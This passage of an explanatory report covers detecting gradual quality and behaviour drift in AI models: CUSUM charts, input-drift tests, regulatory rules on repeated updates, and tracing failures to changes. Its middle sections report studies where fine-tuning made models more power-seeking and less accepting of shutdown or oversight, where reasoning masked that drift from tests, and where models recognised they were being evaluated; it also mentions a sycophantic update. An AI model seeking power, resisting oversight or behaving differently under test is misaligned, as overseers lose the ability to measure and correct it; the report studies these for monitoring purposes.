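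*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*), with an alarm when *S*(*t*) exceeds *h*

Here *z*(*t*) is the number of standard errors by which week *t*'s result falls below the baseline, and the sum starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance *k* every week keeps small chance losses from accumulating. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't offset a later decline.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the user wants to catch quickly, measured in standard errors. Its example uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. With those settings and no noise, the chatbot's sum stays at zero for four weeks and then climbs faster and faster.

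| Week | Loss against baseline, in points | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.28 | 3.03 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 1.52 | 4.94 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.63 | 6.07 |

Without noise, the CUSUM raises an alarm in week 14, when the pass rate is 90.6%, about twelve weeks before the fixed limit does. Noise reduces this lead because one unlucky week can push a result over the fixed limit early, though the CUSUM also tends to cross its threshold sooner. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM has an even chance of raising an alarm by about week 12 and the fixed limit by about week 17, so the realistic lead is closer to five weeks.

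A CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of how far quality has fallen. The textbook's formula divides the sum by the number of weeks since it last left zero, then adds *k*. In week 14 this gives 6.07/10 + 0.5 = 1.11 standard errors, or 0.95 points, while the true loss is 1.4 points. The formula assumes that quality dropped once and stayed at the new level, so for a steady decline it gives the average loss over the last ten weeks. Counting back ten weeks also puts the start of the decline in week 5, although it began in week 1. An engineer looking for the update responsible should therefore start with updates made before week 5.

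### The cost in false alarms

Any alarm sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes sound when nothing has changed. According to tables from the software company SAS, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 that detects only declines gives a false alarm on average once every 931 samples, or about every 18 years with weekly samples. If it also detects improvements, it gives one on average every 465 weeks, or about nine years.

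The next table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm after a sudden, lasting shift. The figures come from the textbook and apply to charts that detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift, in standard errors | Same shift in the example, in points | Three-standard-error limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 44 | 10 |
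| 2 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for big ones, so engineers often run both charts together.

Making the CUSUM more sensitive can add many false alarms for little gain in speed. In the example, lowering *h* to 4 triggers the alarm only one week earlier, in week 13, but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. False alarms also become more frequent when a company monitors many things at once. Even at *h* = 5, fifty separate charts for fifty kinds of question would produce a false alarm about every 19 weeks.

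That is still much better than running an ordinary significance test every week, which at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that a naive monitoring scheme produced many false alarms, while schemes based on CUSUM kept false alarms to roughly the intended rate. Other methods worked better when the aim was to ignore any loss below a chosen tolerance.

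All of this depends on an accurate baseline. If the company estimates its 92% from a single week, that estimate also has a standard error of 0.86 points. If the estimate is 0.86 points too high, every later week looks worse than it is, and a false alarm follows after about ten weeks on average. Averaging ten weeks of results cuts the baseline's standard error to 0.27 points.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the software recalculates it each week as the average of all results so far, the drift lowers the baseline, and the alarm in the example comes in week 23 instead of week 14. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* notes that research on concept drift sets the baseline differently from industrial quality control and contains little about a process's ordinary variation.

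How strongly a lack of alarms suggests stable performance depends on the type of control chart. The Amsterdam blood-culture study by Schinkel and colleagues plotted each month's accuracy separately, along with the change from the month before. The spread of its monthly c-statistics suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.055. If the chart used only three-standard-deviation limits, a lasting drop of that size would have had about a 24% chance of triggering an alarm within the study's twelve months. A CUSUM chart would have been better at detecting slow drift, but with so few positive cultures it would also have needed most of a year.

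CUSUM has worked well in medical AI, but on a sudden drop in performance, which is easier to detect than a slow one. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used it to monitor a model's sensitivity over 200 resampled batches of 1,000 cases each. CUSUM raised few false alarms and detected the drop, which came after the hundredth batch, with little delay. The test provides little evidence of how well CUSUM would detect a slow decline.

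### Tests on inputs alone

A CUSUM of accuracy needs the correct answers. A hospital that predicts admissions within 90 days must wait 90 days for them, and a chatbot company must pay someone to grade replies. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) therefore aims to report drift before the correct answers arrive. Drift detectors usually do this by comparing new inputs with old ones.

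Maximum mean discrepancy is a common measure of the distance between two sets of data. It uses the same kind of calculation as the earlier test for a swapped model, but compares inputs instead of answers. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) calculated this distance between a model's development data and later data, then ran a CUSUM on it.

That study subtracted a tolerance from each relative change between successive distances, then added up the results. This works for finding jumps but can miss slow drift. If the tolerance is 1% per step, a distance that grows by 0.5% at every step never adds anything to the sum. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes the safer form, which compares every value with one fixed average from the original data.

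Window methods compare older data with newer data. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a variable-length window of recent values, which can be inputs or errors. It splits the window into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and discards the older part. In the chatbot example, a simple version that splits the window in half would compare the first 11 weeks with the next 11. The later average is 1.1 points lower, which is just over three standard errors, so it would signal a change in about week 22.

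Discarding the older data makes sense for a model that has to adapt to new conditions. In a safety monitor, however, it resets the baseline, because the method then accepts the lower level as normal. Anyone using the method to watch for cumulative drift should store the original results separately.

A shift in the inputs doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Suppose billing questions rise from 20% to 30% of what a chatbot receives. If it answers every kind of question correctly 92% of the time, its accuracy stays the same. If it gets 80% of billing questions right and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 90.5%, even though it is as good as before at each kind. In the breast-cancer study, changing the mix of patients produced only small drops in sensitivity on one of the datasets, even when the change was large.

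Input tests also miss some of the worst failures. If the company changes its refund policy, customers may keep asking the same questions, so the tests detect no shift even though the chatbot's old answers are now wrong. An input alarm is a good reason to grade more answers, but the presence or absence of an alarm is weak evidence about accuracy.

### A behavioural test that measures its own precision

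Some kinds of drift can't be measured by a simple pass rate. Whether a model would accept being shut down, for example, depends on how someone asks and who interprets the reply. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford University, proposed treating a behavioural test for such traits like a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for the same object and respond correctly to known weights.

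The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. The main test had 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. Another 30 questions tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests came from an existing benchmark. A larger Llama model classified the replies.

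A null test, like weighing an object twice, shows how much a measurement varies when nothing has changed. In one such test, each of 40 versions of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was noise. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

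Kaplan compared two versions by pairing their answers to the same questions. A question that is hard for both versions lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Kaplan also treated the six wordings of a question as related, because treating them as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, which gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, this was about 3 points on self-interest. For Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. By the same formula, it is 3.4 points for the chatbot company's week-to-week comparison, which the decline would take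 34 weeks to reach.

The classifier caused only 2 to 16% of the variability, so a better one would have helped little. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

The null test doesn't cover every source of noise. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different servers, its self-interest scores varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. A company that monitors a model for months will probably change servers. It should therefore repeat the same null test questions on different days and machines, using a copy of the model that it knows hasn't changed.

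### Known doses of harmful training data

For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful content differed. The reference was a copy fine-tuned entirely on correct answers.

The table shows the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points. The last column, explained below, is a measurement taken inside Qwen.

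| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, the 90% confidence interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. Leaving aside differences between servers, the test therefore ruled out a fall of much more than 3 points under those conditions. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower.

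This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort. At a 75% harmful share, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of Qwen's drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning when the software cut it off. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots also seemed to help a little, but this result is less certain.

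It isn't clear why reasoning has this effect. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without it. Reasoning might also increase the influence of its earlier safety training. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the model doesn't appear to have been hiding bad intentions behind good answers. Kaplan suggests repeating the fine-tuning with examples that include reasoning, which would test the first explanation directly.

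If the share of harmful data rose slightly with each update and Qwen were tested only with reasoning on, its scores would barely change for a long time and then drop suddenly. A CUSUM could hardly help, because there would be almost no weekly loss to add up. Some failures that look sudden may therefore be the end of a gradual change that did not show up under the test conditions.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful answers alone lowered Qwen's overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. Averaging partly explains the small overall change, because if two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 18 and 16 points and the others don't move, the overall score falls by less than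 5. The run was also too small to detect an overall fall of that size reliably. Selecting the traits that moved most can exaggerate an effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points.

The choice of reference matters as well. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice made the models refuse fewer harmful requests than the unmodified versions did, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. A comparison between the harmful and correct fine-tunes leaves this loss out, because both had gone through the same training. That is the right comparison for measuring what the harmful answers did. A company that wants to know whether an update made its product less safe should compare it with the version from before the update. (These two results were exploratory, and the harmful-request test could reliably detect only very large changes.)

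The study is a preprint by a single author, and most of the harmful shares had only one training run. Both models are small, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, with one round of fine-tuning that changed a small set of added weights. Kaplan didn't test provider updates or a series of small changes over time. The point at which drift breaks through reasoning could be quite different in a larger model.

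### Readings from inside the model

The last column of the table comes from the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates internally as it processes text. To monitor a trait, researchers compare the activations behind answers that show the trait with those behind answers that don't. The difference gives a direction, and they can measure how far a later version of the model has moved along it. Kaplan used published code by Nghiem and colleagues to do this for seven traits, averaging each reading over 115 prompts. The table shows the reading for power-seeking.

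This reading rose steadily with the harmful share, much like Qwen's behaviour with reasoning off. At a 75% share, both had reached 71% of their full shift. The reading therefore detected drift that did not show in Qwen's answers when reasoning was on. Similarly, the activations of the owl-loving models described earlier stayed shifted after the models stopped mentioning owls.

The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training Qwen only on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift caused by harmful advice, yet its answers about self-interest became no less aligned. An alarm based only on the size of the shift would have gone off for this harmless training. To interpret a reading, a developer needs a second copy of the model with similar but harmless training for comparison, which is expensive if every routine update needs one.

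Measuring the noise correctly also takes substantial resources, because it requires training more than one copy of the model. Two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the selection of test prompts altered the readings by only 1 to 3%. Error bars that account only for the prompts would make the readings look far more precise than they are.

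Internal readings may not give earlier warning than good behavioural tests. In Kaplan's summary of work by Nghiem and colleagues, the internal monitor detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the answers became measurably misaligned. Such monitoring also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Those customers can get some of the same information by testing with reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

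### When the judge changes

Large behavioural tests usually use another model to grade the answers. Kaplan argues that this judge needn't be more capable than the model it grades, because its biases cancel out if it makes the same mistakes before and after a change. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but with yes-or-no grades, a judge that misses some failures makes drift look smaller. The study's medical classifier recognised only 77% of known harmful answers, so when it labelled 54% of a model's answers harmful, the true figure was probably around 70%.

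Drift in the judge itself is a more serious problem. Suppose an update makes the chatbot company's judge stricter, so that it fails an extra 1% of good answers. The pass rate drops by 0.92 points although the chatbot hasn't changed, and the CUSUM will probably raise an alarm within about ten weeks. A judge that slowly becomes more lenient can hide a real decline. Companies that use a hosted model as a judge face both risks whenever the provider changes the model without notice.

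The best defence against a changing judge is to store every answer. When the judge changes, the company can have the new version grade the old answers again. Because the answers are the same, any systematic difference in the grades must come from the judge. Kaplan had the classifier grade 600 stored replies twice and got the same label 98.5% of the time, which gives a sense of how much grades vary when the judge hasn't changed. Open models are useful as judges because the company can keep a copy whose weights won't change. People should still check a sample of grades, since a stable judge can be consistently wrong.

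### Stale questions and models that recognise tests

A fixed set of questions goes out of date, and it may also leak into the training data, which could raise the score while the model gets worse at other tasks. Using a new set every month avoids both problems, but then a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder.

In *RADE* (2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, Abbas, Hassani and Awad recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. If the score falls on both, the model has probably got worse. A fall on the fresh set alone suggests that the questions have become harder or that the permanent set has leaked. The company could separate these explanations from a real decline by having the previous version answer the fresh questions too, if it still has access to that version.

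Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. It can identify requests that someone should check, but it can't detect a worse answer when both versions answer. Because it compares only consecutive versions, it also doesn't show the total change since the first version. If 2% of outcomes change in each of twelve updates, the last version could differ from the first on anywhere from 0% to 24% of requests, so a company should also calculate the measure against the first version.

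A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The resemblance doesn't seem to have affected the results, since answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted as much as answers to the others. In its reasoning, Qwen mentioned being tested for 11 to 15% of questions, both before and after fine-tuning on medical advice.

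If an updated model is better than its predecessor at recognising tests, its score could improve while its behaviour with real users stays the same or gets worse. If both versions recognise tests equally often, the comparison may not be distorted much. Kaplan cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Questions drawn unpredictably from real use would be harder to recognise as tests, but Kaplan had none to compare with, and outside testers rarely have access to users' conversations.

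## How regulators treat a long series of small updates

A regulator has to specify a baseline in its rules, whereas a developer can choose its own for monitoring. The regulator also has to decide whether a company may assess each change separately or must assess the combined effect of all changes since the last review. With a rolling baseline, which moves forward with each update, a product could end up far from the version that reviewers approved.

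Medical devices have some of the most detailed rules on repeated small updates. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,500 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised by June 2026. Manufacturers generally lock the model once the device is cleared or authorised, and any later change requires controlled testing and a regulatory assessment.

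### Software changes under the ordinary US rules

Many medical devices enter the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale (the "predicate"). If the manufacturer later changes the software, it decides for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and therefore needs a new submission. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), FDA tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, and to assess changes separately and together.

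The baseline for comparison stays fixed until FDA next clears the device, but the manufacturer judges whether the total change from it is large enough to require a new submission. If the manufacturer decides it isn't, it documents the change in its own records and FDA doesn't review it beforehand.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise future changes along with the device itself. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and manufacturers can choose whether to use one. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced FDA's December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details below. An FDA presentation based on the 2025 guidance, Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, describes the same three parts:

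- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for updates include a limited number of changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. The plan should also specify how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

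A webinar on the 2024 edition, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. When retraining makes the system 20% faster and its accuracy remains statistically equivalent to the baseline, the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission. But when the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to go back to FDA, because that change isn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety.

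A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. If an update fails its acceptance criteria for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. A plan can't include changes to the device's intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### Separate and combined effects

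FDA asks manufacturers to test the device after each change and to test the planned changes together. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Each comparison can reveal a problem that the other misses. If one update raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and the next lowers it to 82%, the comparison with the original shows a small gain, while the comparison with the previous version shows a serious loss. If a series of updates each lowers sensitivity slightly, comparisons with the previous version show only small losses, while the comparison with the original shows the larger total loss.

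In the impact assessment, the manufacturer should also explain how one change affects another and describe the cumulative impact of all of them. The manufacturer writes this before making the changes, so the assessment is a forecast. Later tests provide evidence of the actual effects, but only on the qualities they measure. For instance, OpenAI's release tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update didn't cover sycophancy.

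The baseline can also move when the manufacturer files a new 510(k). The manufacturer must compare the device with the version of the predicate that FDA cleared before any changes under its plan, so it can't treat its latest update as the reference. But once FDA clears the modified device, it can serve as a predicate too. FDA says it doesn't intend to re-review the adequacy of changes made under the plan, although it needs to understand how the device currently performs.

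Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall up to 2 points below the authorised version. That limit applies to the total decline under the plan, however many updates there are. If FDA then clears the modified device with a new plan that allows another 2 points, and later does so once more, the total loss could reach 6 points. FDA could stop this at each clearance, but its reviewers would have to look back past the previous clearance to see the whole decline.

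### The EU's "substantial modification"

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

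In principle, the first assessment is a fixed baseline. But the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't specify how to treat twenty small changes that affect compliance only in combination. Afdideh and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as substantial, though EU bodies have begun to issue joint guidance. A provider can't safely ignore their combined effect, because the Act requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that the system still complies.

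AI used as a medical device must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which remains the main EU law for such products. According to Afdideh and colleagues, no EU law offers an equivalent of the FDA's change plan. A planned update that is exempt under the AI Act may therefore still need a review under device law.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

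### Decline without an update

Rules about updates don't help when a model gets worse without one, as the CAN score did. Regulators need post-market monitoring to find such cases, but the US system for reporting harm is poorly suited to it. The FDA's database collects individual adverse events, such as an injury or a malfunction. A gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, even if it contributes to many wrong decisions. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which Babic and colleagues judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

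Guerrieri describes draft FDA guidance under which manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release, because changes in the input data can create risks that are hard to identify. In November 2025 the guidance was still a draft, and FDA was asking for comments on which measures to use and what should trigger a response.

EU device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products actively. But Afdideh and colleagues argue that neither the US nor the EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how large a loss is acceptable.

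### Eleven assessments of a sepsis model

Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS to turn these general rules into automatic decisions. They used public data to test it on a model that identifies hospital patients with sepsis. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They retrained the model after each round of new data and tested it on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they never used for training.

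AEGIS applied these rules in order:

1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
3. Approve it conditionally, with extra monitoring, if the drift score of the new data is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

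The drift score is the share of 34 inputs whose distribution has changed significantly. A separate alarm covers the model already in use. It goes off if that model performs badly on the new data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. (Rule 3 also covers concerns about fairness or explainability, but these didn't affect any decision.)

| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
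|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.00 | Approved |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.00 | Approved |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.41 | Approved conditionally |
| 7 | First hospital again | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.00 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.00 | Approved, with alarm |
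| 9 | First hospital again | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.03 | Approved |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.00 | Rejected, with alarm |

AEGIS approved eight of the eleven models, approved one conditionally, sent one to review and rejected one. Afdideh and colleagues designed the last five rounds to produce particular decisions, so the experiment tests whether the rules work as intended. It wasn't a clinical evaluation, and the thresholds were illustrative.

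The eighth decision appears to break the listed rules. Model 7 went to review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference, yet Model 8 was 0.026 below and got full approval. The researchers acknowledge that the reference check would have sent Model 8 to review. They attribute its approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, but that exception isn't in the list of rules.

They also argue that an alarm about the old model strengthens the case for deploying the new one, but that follows only if the new model handles the changed data better. Model 8 had been trained on only 100 distorted records among about 21,000, and its score on the fixed test set is weak evidence of how it would perform on data with more distorted records.

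Chance may have triggered the review of model 7. If 8.8% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, the 0.021 fall in sensitivity amounts to seven or eight more missed patients. When Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test set, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision. The model still ranked patients as well as before, with an AUC of 0.922, and its specificity had risen, so the main change was that it flagged fewer patients.

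Model 9 shows the opposite shift. Its sensitivity was well above the reference, but it flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the first model. AEGIS approved it because the fixed reference applied only to sensitivity, while specificity only had to stay above a floor set far below its usual level. On the same assumption about how many patients had sepsis, false alarms in the test set would have risen from about 250 to 530. A hospital might accept more false alarms in exchange for higher sensitivity, but someone should probably make that decision deliberately.

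Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients from the second hospital, the score never reached 0.30. It reached that level in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500. No batch from the original hospital caused a false alarm.

The difference between the hospitals stayed the same, but the average score rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000. Larger samples make smaller differences statistically significant, so the score partly measures how much data the hospital has collected. A fixed threshold only makes sense for batches of a similar size. Like other tests on inputs, the score can't detect concept drift.

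### A tolerance that lets quality slide

A second AEGIS experiment shows more clearly how a series of permitted updates can add up. A model outlined brain tumours on scans and was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts. The researchers rejected any model that scored below 0.676 or below the most recently approved model, so the second threshold moved with each approval.

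The score rose to 0.742 for model 7, then fell as the researchers added more scans from patients who had not yet had surgery. Under the strict rule, AEGIS rejected all five later models. The researchers then calculated that all five would have passed if a model could score up to 0.019 below the last approved one. The last column applies the same tolerance to a fixed reference of 0.742.

| Model | Score | Change from previous model | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.019, moving reference | Tolerance of 0.019, fixed reference |
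|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | −0.019 | Rejected | Approved | Approved |
| 9 | 0.714 | −0.009 | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
| 10 | 0.706 | −0.008 | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
| 11 | 0.707 | +0.001 | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
| 12 | 0.698 | −0.009 | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |

With the moving reference, a tolerance of 0.019 allows a total loss of 0.044. A floor is useful because it limits such declines, and the floor of 0.676 would eventually have stopped this one.

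However, if model 7's high score was partly luck, the strict rule would keep rejecting later models that were just as good. The average score has a standard error of about 0.022 because scores varied so much between the 200 test patients, though comparing two models on the same patients is probably more precise than this suggests.

The fixed test set may also have become a poor measure of the models' performance. It contained only patients who had already been treated, while all the new scans came from before surgery. As the score on the old test set fell, the score on the new batches generally rose, from 0.892 for model 7 to 0.931 for model 11. The rejected models may have been better for the patients now arriving, or the new batches may have been easier.

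### The case for and against advance approval

Advance approval lets a manufacturer correct drift quickly. According to the National Law Review, AI may need repeated adjustments, and without an approved plan the manufacturer may have to apply to FDA separately before each one. FDA lists observed drift among the possible triggers for retraining, so a plan can cover retraining for drift before any drift appears. Patients would benefit if the alternative is an outdated model that stays in use for years, as EuroSCORE did.

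The main objection is that many permitted updates could make a device very different from the version that was reviewed. FDA's comparison with the original device limits this for every quality with a firm acceptance criterion. It doesn't limit changes in qualities that nobody measures, and a loose criterion can permit a large shift, as model 9's false alarms show.

Repeated testing can weaken even a good criterion. If each of five slightly inadequate models has a 30% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes. FDA therefore asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it. The agency also allows a retest only when the manufacturer finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

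A narrow plan with criteria fixed to the original device seems better than leaving a drifting model alone. The case is weaker for a broad plan, or for one that the manufacturer renews several times, each time from a lower starting point. Device labels that describe each update and current performance, as FDA recommends, would help hospitals notice such a decline, but only if hospitals kept the old labels to compare.

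### Updates to general-purpose chatbots

No comparable system of advance approval appears to cover general-purpose chatbots. FDA regulates software according to its intended use. Guerrieri gives an app with daily motivational tips as an example of software that isn't a medical device, while an app that provides therapy for psychiatric disorders does fall under FDA's oversight. A company therefore normally doesn't need FDA approval to update a general-purpose chatbot, even if many people ask it for medical advice.

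The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation up to date, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a regulator's approval for each update. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is a little closer to the device rules. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't specify which earlier version to compare against or whether small changes count together, and users depend on what companies choose to disclose about most updates.

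Chatbots that treat mental illness could be subject to both kinds of regulation. Guerrieri lists several open questions about change plans for such devices, including how specific a planned change can be when the product uses generative AI, and what limits automatic updates would need. The questions are even harder if the manufacturer builds its device on another company's hosted model, because it can't list a change in its plan without knowing that the model's provider will make that change.

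## Why a failure is hard to trace to one change

When a system fails after many updates, people want to know which change caused the failure. They may be asking which change came last, which changes were necessary for the failure, or how much each one contributed. These questions can have different answers even with perfect measurements of every effect.

### Three changes and one failure

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. It switches to a faster model, shortens the system prompt and relaxes an automatic check on the answers. Before the changes, 2% of answers contain a serious error. With any one change the rate is 3%, with any two it is 5%, and with all three it is 20%. This could happen if each change weakens a different safeguard and the safeguards that haven't been weakened catch most of the errors.

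Together the changes raise the error rate by 18 points. The table shows three ways to measure each change's part in that.

| Method | Points for each change | Total | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the change alone | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 | Predicting what the change does by itself |
| Remove it from the full set | 20 − 5 = 15 | 45 | Deciding what to undo |
| Shapley value | (1 + 2 + 15) ÷ 3 = 6 | 18 | Dividing the whole rise into shares |

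Adding each change alone to the original system shows what a team would find if it tested only its own change. The three results leave 15 of the 18 points unexplained.

Removing one change from the full set shows what rolling it back would achieve. Undoing any one of the three cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, so all three were needed to produce the 20% rate, and the company can undo whichever is easiest. Adding the three 15-point reductions to get 45 has no practical meaning, because undoing two changes lowers the rate by 17 points, not 30.

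Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them here, the company imagines making the changes in every possible order and records how much the error rate rises at each step. Whichever change comes first adds 1 point, the next adds 2 and the last adds 15. There are six possible orders, and each change comes first, second and last in two of them, so each adds 6 points on average.

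Shapley values always add up to the total, which helps if several teams have to share the cost of a failure. But they don't predict the effect of undoing a change. Suppose any two of the three changes were enough to raise the error rate to 20%, and the third made no further difference. The Shapley values would still be 6 points each, since (1 + 17 + 0) ÷ 3 = 6, but undoing any one change would leave the error rate at 20%.

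Equal shares also hide the interaction between the changes. In the original example, the separate effects account for 3 points. Each of the three pairs adds 1 point beyond its separate effects, for another 3. The remaining 12 points appear only when all three changes are present, and splitting them equally is only a convention.

### The search for the first bad version

Engineers often look for the cause of a failure by bisection. They test the version halfway between a known good version and a later bad one, then repeat the search in the half where the failure began. Searching 64 updates takes six tests, and the method works well if a single update caused the failure.

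In the refund example, bisection finds only the change that pushed the error rate over the threshold. If the company counts an error rate above 10% as bad, the search always leads to the last change the company made. If it had made the same changes in a different order, the search would have led to a different one. In a similar case among the Claude faults of 2025, a compiler bug did visible harm only after engineers removed an old patch. A search through Anthropic's releases would probably have found the removal of the patch and not the bug.

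When a system declines slowly, the update that bisection identifies depends on how the searcher defines "bad". In the earlier example, twelve updates each lowered a pass rate that started at 95% by 0.8 points. Bisection would identify update 7 if the limit were 90% and update 9 if it were 88%, even though all twelve did the same damage.

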